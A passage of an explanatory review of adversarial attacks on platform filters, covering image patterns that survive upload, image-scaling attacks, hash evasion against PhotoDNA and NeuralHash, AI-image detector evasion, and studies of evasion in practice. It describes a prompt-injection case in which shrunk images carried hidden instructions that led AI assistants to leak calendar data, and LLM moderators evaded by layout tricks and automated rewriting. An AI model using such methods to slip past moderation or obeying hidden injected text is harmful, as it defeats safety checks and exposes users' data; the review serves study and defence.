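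Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photos, each with a randomly chosen target label. They distorted each altered photo in 1,000 random ways, combining rotation, resizing, shifting, brightness changes and added noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label to 96.4% of the distorted versions.

They then moved on to solid objects, where the attacker controls the surface colours and the camera can be anywhere. For any one camera position, the image is Mx + b, where x is the surface colours, M specifies which part of the surface appears at each pixel, and b is the background. This simple form lets the program compute gradients through the rendering, but it must recalculate M and b for each new position. The team also simulated lighting, camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer.

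The best-known example, which Comiter also uses, is a turtle that Athalye and colleagues printed with a surface pattern aimed at the label "rifle". They photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier answered "rifle" for 82% of the photos, gave another wrong label for 16%, and recognised a turtle in 2%. The attack worked less often on a baseball with a pattern aimed at "espresso", which the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59% of photos, something else wrong in 31%, and correctly in 10%. Without the patterns, the classifier labelled both printed objects correctly every time.

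An attacker generally has to change the picture more for the pattern to survive a wider range of distortions. A pattern that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees can be fainter than one that must also survive shifting and resizing.

### Patterns made for one platform

For an upload, the relevant distortions are the platform's own. Rounding is an obstacle here, because the gradient through it is zero almost everywhere: moving a coefficient from 37 to 38 changes nothing in the output. Liu and colleagues get around this by replacing the rounded value during the search with

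round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For the coefficient of 37 with a step of 16, x is 2.3125. True rounding gives 2, and the formula gives about 2.03. The formula never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125, and it has a slope that the search can follow.

This accounts for JPEG compression but not the enhancement filters, so the team trained a neural network to imitate the rest of the processing. They uploaded 3,000 altered pictures to a platform, downloaded them, and trained the network to predict the downloaded version from the uploaded one. The attack then raises two losses at once, one for the altered picture and one for the imitated download. To compare this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent, the team sent pictures made with each method through the real platforms.

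| Platform and budget | Test pictures | Ordinary attack, before and after upload | Upload-aware attack, before and after upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 1/255 | 200 | 98% → 45% | 99% → 93% |
| WeChat, 3/255 | 100 | 100% → 20% | 92% → 64% |
| QQ, 2/255 | 50 | 100% → 8% | 100% → 60% |

On Facebook, even the ordinary patterns still worked almost half the time, with a budget of just one brightness step. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate fell from 100% to 12%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because its minimal changes move the picture only just past the boundary between two labels. The simple one-step fast gradient sign attack kept 81.5%, more than the multi-step attack with the same budget. Repeated steps may make a pattern depend on exact pixel values, which compression then changes, much as patterns can overfit to a surrogate model.

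The upload-aware patterns were less useful on other platforms. Those built for Facebook succeeded only 25% of the time when sent through WeChat and 26% through QQ, slightly above the 19.5% and 21% for ordinary patterns. Patterns tuned to Facebook's 2023 settings may also do worse on Facebook today.

All these attacks were white-box and accepted any wrong label. Someone attacking a hidden filter needs a pattern that survives both the upload and the move to a different model, and the losses can add up. *Three-in-One* (2024) tested this on systems that search for photos of the same person, using a single pattern trained on simulated uploads with a budget of 16/255. Without the pattern, one system had a retrieval precision of about 89%. A pattern computed on that same system lowered precision to 6.9%, and compression at quality 60 raised it only to 8.7%. A pattern computed on a different network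 lowered precision to 16.5%, and compression raised it to 26.9%. Compression undid more of the attack in the second case, though precision stayed far below 89%.

### Which black-box attacks survive?

Most attacks that rely on a hidden model's scores ignore compression. For a June 2025 comparison, *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues altered photos of cats until a classifier labelled them "dog", then compressed the photos as JPEG files. They counted a picture as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05.

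| Attack | How it changes the picture | Survived | Lost less than 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | Blurred changes in the areas that matter most | 18.67% | 89.33% |
| Square Attack | Large squares | 15.33% | 26.67% |
| SimBA | One pixel value at a time | 2.00% | 4.00% |
| SimBA-DCT | One frequency at a time | 1.33% | 4.67% |

ECLIPSE, the team's own method, estimates the gradient from a sample of pixels and blurs the estimate before using it, so neighbouring pixels change together. Panebianco and colleagues think that ECLIPSE and Square Attack survived better because their patterns are coarser, which fits the way JPEG rounds. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because SimBA-DCT mainly changes low frequencies and it did worst. JPEG's rounding can still remove a coarse change if it is too weak.

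ECLIPSE looks very different on the two survival measures. On the strict measure, it leads Square Attack by only about three percentage points. The looser measure is hard to interpret because ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5. A picture that starts just above 0.5 and loses 0.25 may no longer count as a dog. All four attacks had a budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, and most of their patterns failed even though they were far larger than the cat attack's.

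Patterns computed on several surrogates have done much better. Jia and colleagues compressed their altered pictures at quality 75 before showing them to six commercial vision-language models. With 100 pairs per model, the attack succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% without compression. Two earlier attacks succeeded 64.0% and 55.7% of the time after compression. The large budget probably helps, and so does varying the brightness and colour during the search, which works like expectation over transformation.

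Compression at the same quality made other attacks much less successful. *GapAttack* (2026) tried to make a model describe a chosen target. Its best success rate after compression was 35.0%, compared with 31.0% for a simpler attack. Averaged over the five settings tested, the two rates were nearly equal, at 23.2% and 23.4%.

Survival therefore depends on how the attacker made the pattern, and compression alone is an unreliable defence. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), people who make patterns to protect their own photos also design them to survive compression, by moving them into frequencies that it preserves. For attacks on detectors of AI-generated pictures, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that light compression helped the detectors slightly, but heavier compression did not.

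### Pictures that change when they shrink

An image-scaling attack relies on the system shrinking the picture. The attacker makes a large picture that looks harmless but becomes a different picture when shrunk. *Decamouflage* (2020) illustrates this with a photo of a sheep that becomes a picture of a wolf, and credits Xiao and colleagues with the first practical demonstration of the attack.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some pixels and throw away the rest. A program can reduce a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, or one in sixteen overall. An attacker who knows which pixels the program keeps can use them for the wolf and leave the rest as the sheep. The altered pixels are scattered over the full-size picture, so a person mostly sees the sheep, but the smaller picture shows only the wolf.

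Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but often give some of them much more weight than others, so the attacker changes the pixels that count most. In the notation of *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), the attacker looks for a small change Δ such that

S + Δ looks like S, and scale(S + Δ) looks like T

where S is the sheep and T is the wolf.

The classifier receives a picture of a wolf and correctly labels it "wolf". *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial example. The attacker needs to know how the system shrinks pictures, but nothing about the model.

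Older image classifiers were the usual targets, because they accepted only one small picture size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, brought the attack to AI assistants. It describes pictures in which written instructions to the assistant become readable only after shrinking. The pictures worked against several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and against the AI service Genspark. In one demonstration, a user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, and its hidden text caused private calendar data to be sent to an attacker. The user could not have spotted the text, because they had no preview of the smaller version.

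Sources disagree somewhat about how easy this is to fix. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that antialiasing, which smooths a picture before shrinking it so that a few pixels can't dominate the result, completely stopped the attacks it tested and reduced performance by only a couple of percent. Trail of Bits argues against relying on finding the safest shrinking method, since attacks are not limited to common methods. It recommends that services refuse oversized pictures instead of shrinking them, or at least show users exactly what the model will receive.

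## Which platform systems have been fooled in experiments?

Besides sorting photos into categories, platforms compare uploaded music and pictures with libraries of known material, and they can look for signs that AI made a picture. Ad blockers run on the user's computer instead of the platform's, but they also have to recognise content that someone may have altered to fool them.

### Copyright matching

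YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with material that copyright owners have submitted. YouTube keeps the method secret, so *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) bases its attack on a published method from the music recognition app Shazam.

Shazam's method starts with a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. It keeps only the peaks, the points stronger than everything near them. Their positions are the song's fingerprint, and two recordings match if enough of their peaks coincide. Ordinary noise rarely moves a peak, so the method also works on poor recordings.

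The attack works by moving the peaks. Saadatpanah and colleagues wrote a small neural network that computes a similar fingerprint and used it as a surrogate model for projected gradient descent. Changing the signal by at most 3.8% of its range, which people could not hear, removed 99% of the fingerprint on the surrogate. But the search could achieve this by moving each peak a single position on the chart, and a different system might still accept peaks that close to the originals, so for the attack on real services they made the search move the peaks much farther.

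Content ID and AudioTag, a free music recognition service, both identified 30-second clips of Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok" but missed the altered versions. Both also missed a "remix" version, whose fingerprint was moved towards that of another song to make the added sound seem more natural.

AudioTag was easier to fool than Content ID. A change of 3% of the signal's range was enough, and listeners would not easily notice it. Fooling Content ID required a 10% change, which was quite noticeable, although anyone could still recognise the songs.

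Random noise also worked if it was loud enough, at 12% for AudioTag and 32% for Content ID. The computed patterns were only three to four times as efficient as noise, whereas a white-box attack on a large picture can be hundreds of times as efficient. The surrogate was probably a rough match for the real systems, particularly YouTube's. Saadatpanah and colleagues, who say they are not experts in audio, expect specialists could make the changes much harder to hear.

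They also argue that copyright matching is unusually vulnerable to attack. An uploader sends the file directly, so the pattern does not have to survive being recorded through a microphone. Most uploads contain nothing protected, so a system that acted on uncertain matches would block many innocent people. Its owner therefore has to set it to act only on confident matches, which means an attacker only needs to make the match less confident.

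Two songs are a very small sample, and YouTube may have changed Content ID since 2019. Saadatpanah and colleagues notified the affected companies before publication but report no reply.

### Ad blockers that look at the page

Most ad blockers work from lists of web addresses and pieces of page code that belong to ads. Publishers respond by changing the code. Facebook, for example, repeatedly rearranged the code behind the word "Sponsored" so that blockers could not find it, while readers saw no difference. Some developers therefore turned to perceptual ad blockers, which identify ads by how the page looks to a person.

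Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, attacked seven ad-detecting image classifiers. Three searched for the small AdChoices logo that many ads carry. Another three examined frames, the separate sections of a page in which websites usually load ads. The last, the team's own imitation of Adblock Plus's unreleased Sentinel project, drew a box around each ad in a screenshot of the whole page.

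The test material came from ten leading news websites. Even without an attack, the screenshot detector missed 6 of 30 ads, and one frame classifier missed 21 of 39. With an attack, the team could hide ads or logos from all seven systems, with success rates at or near 100%. For the frame classifiers, pixel changes of 2/255 to 4/255 were enough.

The screenshot detector was the hardest to attack because nobody controls the whole page. The publisher writes the articles, an advertising network fills the ad frames, and neither knows exactly what the other will show. Tramèr and colleagues therefore searched for a single pattern that worked across 200 screenshots, like the universal patterns described earlier. The publisher lays this pattern over the whole page as a 99% transparent mask, and readers can still click on everything underneath. On 20 new screenshots, the mask hid every ad from the detector.

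Attackers can also benefit when a blocker removes things that are not ads. A publisher can add a harmless decoy that the blocker mistakes for an ad. If the decoy disappears, the publisher knows that the reader uses a blocker and can refuse to show the page. A small footer designed by the team triggered false detections on 19 of the 20 pages.

Other users can also exploit false detections. In one demonstration, a Facebook user, Jerry, posts an altered picture that causes the ad blocker to hide a harmless post by another user, Tom. Jerry doesn't have permission to remove Tom's post, but the blocker can change anything on the page. The attack works because the detector uses the entire screenshot to locate each ad, so pixels in Jerry's post can affect the box it draws around Tom's.

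The developer can't prevent both kinds of attack by adjusting the blocker's sensitivity, because raising it makes the blocker easier to trigger with decoys and lowering it lets more altered ads through. Even if the blocker could reliably detect altered content, the developer would still not know whether it should hide or show that content. The blocker also runs on the user's computer, so attackers can download it, study its code and take their time preparing patterns, while the blocker has to decide almost immediately. Tramèr and colleagues call this essentially "the worst threat model for visual classifiers".

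The same researchers found this weakness in an audio classifier. AdblockRadio, an open-source radio player, turns down the volume or changes station when its classifier detects an ad. The researchers added almost inaudible noise to the ads in the project's demonstration podcast, and the player no longer detected them.

### Matching known pictures

A platform can use a perceptual hash to block a known picture. Saving or resizing the picture changes the file, so a search for identical files would miss it. The simplest perceptual hash, the average hash, shrinks the picture to a small grid and writes 1 for each cell brighter than average and 0 for the rest.

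Suppose the grid has eight cells with brightness values 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 90, 50 and 30. The average is 105, so the hash is 11001000. Making every cell 10 steps brighter also raises the average by 10, so the hash stays the same. If a caption raises the third cell from 60 to 130, the average becomes about 114 and the hash becomes 11101000, which differs in one place.

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of places where they differ. The platform treats two pictures as the same if the distance between their hashes is no greater than a threshold it chooses. With a threshold of 1, the captioned copy still matches.

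Real hashes are longer. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) lists three prominent ones: Microsoft's PhotoDNA with 1,152 bits, Meta's PDQ with 256 and Apple's NeuralHash with 96. Platforms use PhotoDNA mainly to find known images of child sexual abuse. Systems that measure distance in other ways also need a threshold.

No threshold is right for every picture. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large picture collection, used a common hash called pHash to remove duplicates. Copies of one picture, saved again with slightly different colours, could have hashes four bits apart. But some unrelated pictures, including a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each against a plain background, had hashes only one bit apart. A threshold loose enough to catch all the copies would also have matched these.

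#### When a known picture no longer matches

An attacker who wants to avoid a match looks for a change that people hardly notice but that moves the hash past the threshold. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) ran a large test of this attack on research copies of several hash systems. The attack succeeded with more than 99.9% of pictures, without using the systems' inner workings. The successful changes varied a lot, so the researchers doubt that a simple fix would stop it.

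In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) gave a mathematical description of PhotoDNA that produced the same results as the system on a large set of test pictures. They used it to change pictures so that they stopped matching but looked the same to a person. The attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop.

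In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) tested live reverse image search engines, which people use to find where a picture came from. They used a public hash to compute changes to 50 photos of faces, then searched for each photo before and after alteration. The table shows how often a correct match appeared among the first ten results and what share of the results were irrelevant.

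| Search engine | Correct match, original photo | Correct match, altered photo | Irrelevant results, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% → 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% → 66% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% → 90% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% → 100% |

Hao and colleagues describe the attack as 100% successful on both TinEye and Bing. The TinEye result is much stronger, because Bing had already failed to find two-thirds of the original photos. These figures come from a second round of tests, after a first round with five photos and weaker changes had much less effect on TinEye and Google.

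Altering a picture could keep people from finding corrections to false claims about it. After the 2020 US election, a picture spread online that supposedly showed a Pennsylvania election worker filling out ballots. The worker was copying damaged ballots while observers from both parties watched, but someone had cropped the observers out. A Google search for the cropped picture returned 160 results, including a newspaper's correction, but returned none after Hao and colleagues altered the picture.

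#### When a harmless picture matches

An attacker can also make a harmless picture match a banned one and send it to someone else, whose account may then come under suspicion. Deryck and colleagues also produced pairs of different-looking pictures with exactly the same PhotoDNA hash. Researchers had already done the same with NeuralHash in 2021, soon after Apple announced a plan to use it to scan users' photos. Apple later withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security.

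False matches also happen when nobody has altered a picture. NeuralHash has 2⁹⁶ possible values. A set of n pictures contains about n²/2 pairs, so if the values were evenly spread, it would take roughly 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 281 trillion, before two were likely to share a hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found several pairs with matching hashes among only 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, photos of faces. Portraits have similar layouts, which makes false matches more likely, but they are also among the most common photos people take.

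Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found pairs with nearly identical PhotoDNA hashes after about 25,000 to 131,000 pictures, depending on the threshold. A set of that size contains between 300 million and 9 billion pairs. The European Commission had put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. The two researchers trace this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, but they found no explanation of how he arrived at it. If it is meant as a rate per comparison, it looks too low for pictures like the ones they tested.

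Apple had said that the chance of its system wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. The new pairs do not directly refute this, because Apple's plan required several matches before anyone could examine an account.

#### How the operators replied

According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Apple reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose that Apple has not disclosed. The two researchers describe their talks with Microsoft as constructive and say their results hold for the version of PhotoDNA now in use. The news site CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the separate attacks by Deryck and colleagues affect the deployed version, with details withheld for safety.

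Organisations that use these tools give more weight to how the tools have performed. In 2023, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection answered an open letter from academics, writing that it had used such tools to get millions of abuse images and videos removed from the internet. Responding to the warning that attackers could frame innocent people and flood the police with false matches, it said that people could abuse fire departments in the same way.

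Human review is the usual safeguard. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends it against false matches, and Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) mentions it for reported cases as the company extends hash matching to more of its services. Reviewers can immediately recognize a harmless picture that was wrongly matched, but they never see a banned picture that no longer matches, because the system doesn't send it to them. If the scanning takes place on a user's own device, as in Apple's plan, reviewing a false match also means a stranger looks at a private photo.

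A hash can become harder to evade without producing many more false matches. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tested an added defence on eight hashes, and the false match rate rose clearly for only one, from 0.1% to 0.3%. Another hash already had a false match rate of 100% in this test, and the defence did not fix that.

### Detectors of AI-generated pictures

Most detectors of AI-generated pictures are classifiers trained on real and generated pictures. Others need no such training. They use an image generator's autoencoder, the part that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds pictures from its own generator more accurately than real photos, so these detectors treat a small rebuilding error as a sign that a picture is AI-generated.

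*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, from August 2026, tested three detectors of the second kind on 300 generated pictures and 100 real ones. The attack changes a generated picture so that the autoencoder rebuilds it badly, which makes it look real to the detector. With changes of just 3/255 or 4/255, the detectors did no better than guessing at telling which of two random pictures, one generated and one real, was AI-made (a measure called AUC). Patterns computed on one generator's autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another generator's.

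In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (October 2026), Awad, Elhady and colleagues tested four trained detectors on pictures from five generators. Recall, the share of generated pictures that a detector flags, averaged 90.36% without an attack. Each of three attacks with full access to the detector reduced recall to below 2%. One of these, Tricker, is a network that learns to disguise pictures in general. Training it takes a little under two and a half hours on average, after which it can alter a picture in about 13 milliseconds, while the other two attacks need up to 16 seconds.

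Detectors that the attacker had not used to make the patterns kept an average recall of between 46% and 68%. The results depended heavily on which detector was used for training and which was attacked. Models trained to trick RINE reduced GramNet's recall to 6%, but models trained to trick GramNet left RINE's recall at 96%, the same as with no attack.

#### The effect of JPEG alone

Awad and colleagues also compressed both attacked and unattacked pictures as JPEG files at quality 75. The table shows recall in each case. The last column shows recall under MIG, one of the two slower attacks, averaged over patterns made for the other three detectors.

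| Detector | Original pictures | JPEG, no attack | JPEG after a transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GramNet | 93.54% | 0.48% | 0.2% |
| D³ | 87.57% | 63.18% | 44.6% |
| RINE | 95.98% | 72.87% | 67.0% |
| SPAI | 84.34% | 83.75% | 73.7% |
| Average | 90.36% | 55.07% | 46.4% |

Compression alone cut GramNet's recall from 93.54% to 0.48%, which left very little recall for the attack to reduce. Anyone who saw only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that the attack had defeated GramNet almost completely. With one set of Tricker patterns, GramNet's recall after compression was 1.58%, slightly higher than with compression alone.

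A fair test of the attack therefore compares pictures that have gone through the same processing, with and without the attack. On average, compression lowered recall by 35 percentage points, and the transferred attack lowered it by another 9. The attack is not weak, since it brought average recall down to about 46% without compression. But on a platform that compresses uploads this way, someone posting an AI-generated picture would often escape these detectors without trying to evade them.

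GramNet's recall is measured only on generated pictures, so it doesn't show whether GramNet can still tell them apart from real ones after compression. GramNet may give every compressed picture a lower score, in which case a different threshold could restore some of its performance. Checking this would require testing it on compressed real photos.

In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (April 2026), Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth attacked two detectors they had trained themselves. They limited the attack to a strip at the top or bottom of the picture, where a meme might have its caption. The strip covered 22% of the picture's height, and the attack had a budget of 16/255. Their search included simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. For one detector, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.705, and the share of generated pictures that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%. The results do not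 include a separate figure for pictures that went through the simulated processing without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the change the attack caused.

The 78% figure is also doubtful. Budhkar and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.5% under the same attack, which is impossible if half of the test pictures were generated and 78% of those fooled the detector. Elsewhere they give an AUC of 0.938 and a rate of 35.6% for what they call the same detector and strip. Those numbers are very close to their results for a single pattern shared by all pictures, so they may have mixed up the two attacks. It is safer to assume a rate of about a third.

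### Deployed services and research copies

These experiments differ in how close they came to a working platform.

| What the researchers attacked | Systems | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A live service | Content ID, AudioTag and four image search engines | Whether the attacks still work, since the tests date from 2019 and 2021 |
| Real software that the researchers ran themselves | NeuralHash, PhotoDNA, AdblockRadio and the ad blocker Percival | What other checks a platform or user would apply |
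| A research copy or research detector | The imitation of Sentinel, the hash systems in Jain and colleagues' test and all nine AI-image detectors | Whether the attacks would work on a deployed system |

The live tests are the most direct evidence that attacks can get past a service's full processing, but they used only two songs and 50 photos. The tests of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash are much larger and use the real hash functions, and the companies' replies support the results. But these tests cover only one step of the process. A platform can choose its own threshold, run other classifiers on the same picture and ask a person to check it.

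All the evidence on AI-image detectors comes from the laboratory. In the three 2026 studies, nobody uploaded an altered AI-generated picture to a social network to see whether the network would label it.

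## What do people who evade filters do in practice?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. People who post banned material for money mostly use the simpler method of making the picture visibly worse until the filter stops recognising it, and they count on their audience to put up with the lower quality.

### Explicit pictures on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo

The most detailed evidence comes from *Stealthy Porn* (2019), by Yuan, Tang and colleagues. Between March and August 2018, they downloaded about 4.04 million pictures from busy forums on Baidu Tieba and from comments on popular Sina Weibo accounts. Both Chinese platforms ban explicit pictures, but advertisers post them to promote pornographic apps, gambling sites and other illicit products.

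The team's program, Malèna, looked for pictures that contained both contact details, such as a QR code, and an explicit image of a person. It examined each person separately, because an advertiser has to leave something recognisable to keep the audience interested. It then ran the flagged pictures through four explicit-content detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the 4,353 that at least one detector had missed.

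| Change to the picture | Share of the 4,353 pictures |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent layers | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many pictures combine several changes. A person can easily see all of them.

Of the pictures that got past at least one detector, 35.6% got past all four. This is not a general evasion rate, because the team left out pictures that every detector caught. For example, if advertisers post 100 altered pictures, all four detectors catch 60 of them, and 14 get past all four, the general evasion rate is 14%, but the rate among the 40 pictures that at least one detector missed is 35%.

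Malèna's mistakes could also inflate the figure. If it flags a harmless photo of an athlete, the four detectors will probably all correctly pass it, and the photo will count as having evaded them. In a test on 500 labelled pictures, about 9% of Malèna's flags were mistakes. Yuan and colleagues describe the pictures from the two platforms as confirmed, so they may have removed most such cases.

The team also looked for computed patterns by searching their collection for pictures that looked almost unaltered but got past all four detectors. They found none. To check that Malèna could find such pictures, they made 200 with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Yahoo's detector missed all of them, and Malèna caught 196. This is good evidence that the advertisers were not using gradients in 2018, but the search covered only pictures that fooled all four detectors. Patterns often fail to transfer between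 detectors, so the search would probably have missed one computed for a single platform's filter.

The advertisers had little reason to try anything more sophisticated, since someone who expects to lose most of their accounts needs many easily made pictures more than a few perfect ones. By the end of August 2018, 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved were gone. The largest campaign used 1,325 pictures, 1,238 of them versions of the same one. In another case, 251 users posted a single picture 4,171 times.

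These habits may be partly specific to China, where strict rules give advertisers more reason to disguise explicit pictures. A smaller check on Twitter found six such pictures among 80,000, or about 0.008%, compared with 0.11% on the two Chinese platforms.

### What platforms have reported

In a 2019 Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Business Standard, a Facebook spokesman said that people who tried to trick the company's image recognition were often selling banned items such as drugs or guns, and that most of their approaches were rudimentary. After the Christchurch mosque shootings that year, people uploaded millions of copies of the gunman's live stream. They edited the video slightly or filmed it again, so Facebook could not rely on the digital fingerprint of the original.

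The article also describes a possible exception. Engineers at ZeroFOX, a security company, found a fake profile of a public figure whose photo had tiny white dots across the face. They suspected that someone had added the dots to fool a filter for celebrity impersonators. Even if they were right, that person may have placed the dots by guesswork.

People who evade filters often guess at what will work. After Facebook published details of Rosetta, its tool for reading the text in pictures, followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory made memes with obscured fonts and backwards writing. According to WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook's Meme-Reading AI*, it was unclear whether any of this worked, or how seriously anyone had tested it.

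Meta, Facebook's parent company, now reports regularly on the people it removes. The executive summary of its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes scammers who use AI to mass-produce profiles and images, and about 575,000 accounts from Pakistan that someone was probably saving for later use. The summary does not mention computed image patterns. This is only weak evidence that people who evade filters don't use them, because the report covers fraud, influence operations, terrorism, spyware and the misuse of AI, not the everyday filtering of nudity or violence.

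### How well do crude changes work?

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google built a public test by applying 22 visible changes to ImageNet photos, including overlays, distortions and blends with other pictures. They write that these resemble changes people have used against Google's own image filters. They made each change as damaging as they could while a person could still recognise what was in at least 48 of 50 sample photos.

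The team kept three of the changes out of training. A model got credit for a photo only if it correctly classified all three altered versions, because a real evader can keep trying until something works. Models trained on the other 19 handled those well but improved much less on the three new ones. A fairly large network trained on all 19 did worse on the new changes than larger, more modern models that had not been trained on any of them.

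Training a model on computed patterns did not help either, and with a budget of 4/255 it made the model worse at recognising visibly altered photos. Training on visibly altered photos gave no protection against computed patterns. A platform that chose its filter by RobustBench score could therefore end up with one that is easier to fool with ordinary photo-editing software.

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) reported tests of commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, using about 600,000 queries in total. To compare the three services, the researchers applied seven simple edits to a sample of 1,000 pictures from a pornography dataset. They counted only pictures that a service had flagged before the edit, so their figures, unlike the 35.6% above, are true evasion rates for the pictures they tested.

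Three of the edits changed only the colours and had no strength setting. Each was tried on three services, and in eight of the nine combinations of edit and service, between 1% and 8% of pictures got through. In the ninth, 44% did. Edits with adjustable strength, such as noise and blur, could get more pictures through. One kind of noise got 46% of pictures past Amazon's service while keeping a similarity score of at least 0.6, where 1 means identical to the original.

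At least one old trick, converting a picture to shades of grey, now seems to do little. Yuan and colleagues thought that the detectors of 2018 relied partly on skin colour, which the conversion removes. In the 2026 tests, it got only 1% to 4% of pictures through. But even 4% may be enough for an advertiser who can post a thousand versions.

### Text that people can read and moderators miss

Written posts can exploit the same difference between people and software. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gets little information about how the text looks on a screen. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, hid harmful words in harmless text and used spacing, emphasis and position to make them stand out to readers. They first ran a user study to find layouts that people could read reliably, then tested those layouts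 on 13 moderation systems.

With only three queries to the moderator, the attack produced texts whose harmful content people recognised more than 86% of the time. The moderation systems detected less than 1% of these texts. The method depends on what formatting a platform allows, because the hidden words no longer stand out to readers if the platform strips out the layout.

Yang and colleagues designed their own attack, whereas *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started with texts by real evaders. Its team, based mainly at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 texts that had got past moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms before users reported them. The writers had used wordplay, such as similar-sounding words, split characters and coded expressions. The collection can't show how common wordplay is, because the team used a language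 model to select texts that showed signs of deliberate evasion.

Jian and colleagues then automated the process. Over twelve rounds, a language model rewrote the texts in similar ways and revised its strategy based on which ones the moderator caught. They used seven leading models as moderators, and on average 80.3% of the rewritten texts got through with their meaning intact. The rates ranged from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1.

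A language model also judged whether the meaning was intact. People checked a sample of the texts it accepted and found that 83.8% had kept their harmful meaning. The 80.3% rate shows that someone can automate evasion without gradients or access to the moderator's weights. It does not measure how often ordinary users succeed, because it is for a machine that can try repeatedly.

### Did researchers study the wrong attacker?

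In July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences had assumed an attacker who does not exist. Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, was a co-author. The group sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each type.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
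|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | No compelling example found |
| A given input, changed visibly but with the same content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards are watching |
| Anything that delivers a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

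People watching the illegal stream want it to get past the filter, so they don't mind a cropped picture or a strange border. The same is largely true of the audience for the advertisements on Baidu Tieba. An attacker with such an audience gains little from keeping every pixel within 8/255 of the original.

Gilmer and colleagues also questioned the famous stop sign attack. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning or depends on the lighting or camera angle. They accept that small patterns are worth studying for other reasons, such as understanding how networks work. But they object to presenting a defence against such patterns as a security improvement without naming a realistic attacker.

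For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

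*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) refers to more than 9,000 phishing sites that "evaded" a commercial detector. These are apparently the same pages, but the original claim was only that the detector was uncertain about them and that experts had to check them.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of attack algorithms. But the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so an attack that uses few queries may still take a lot of human work. Only three of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences gave any cost in dollars.

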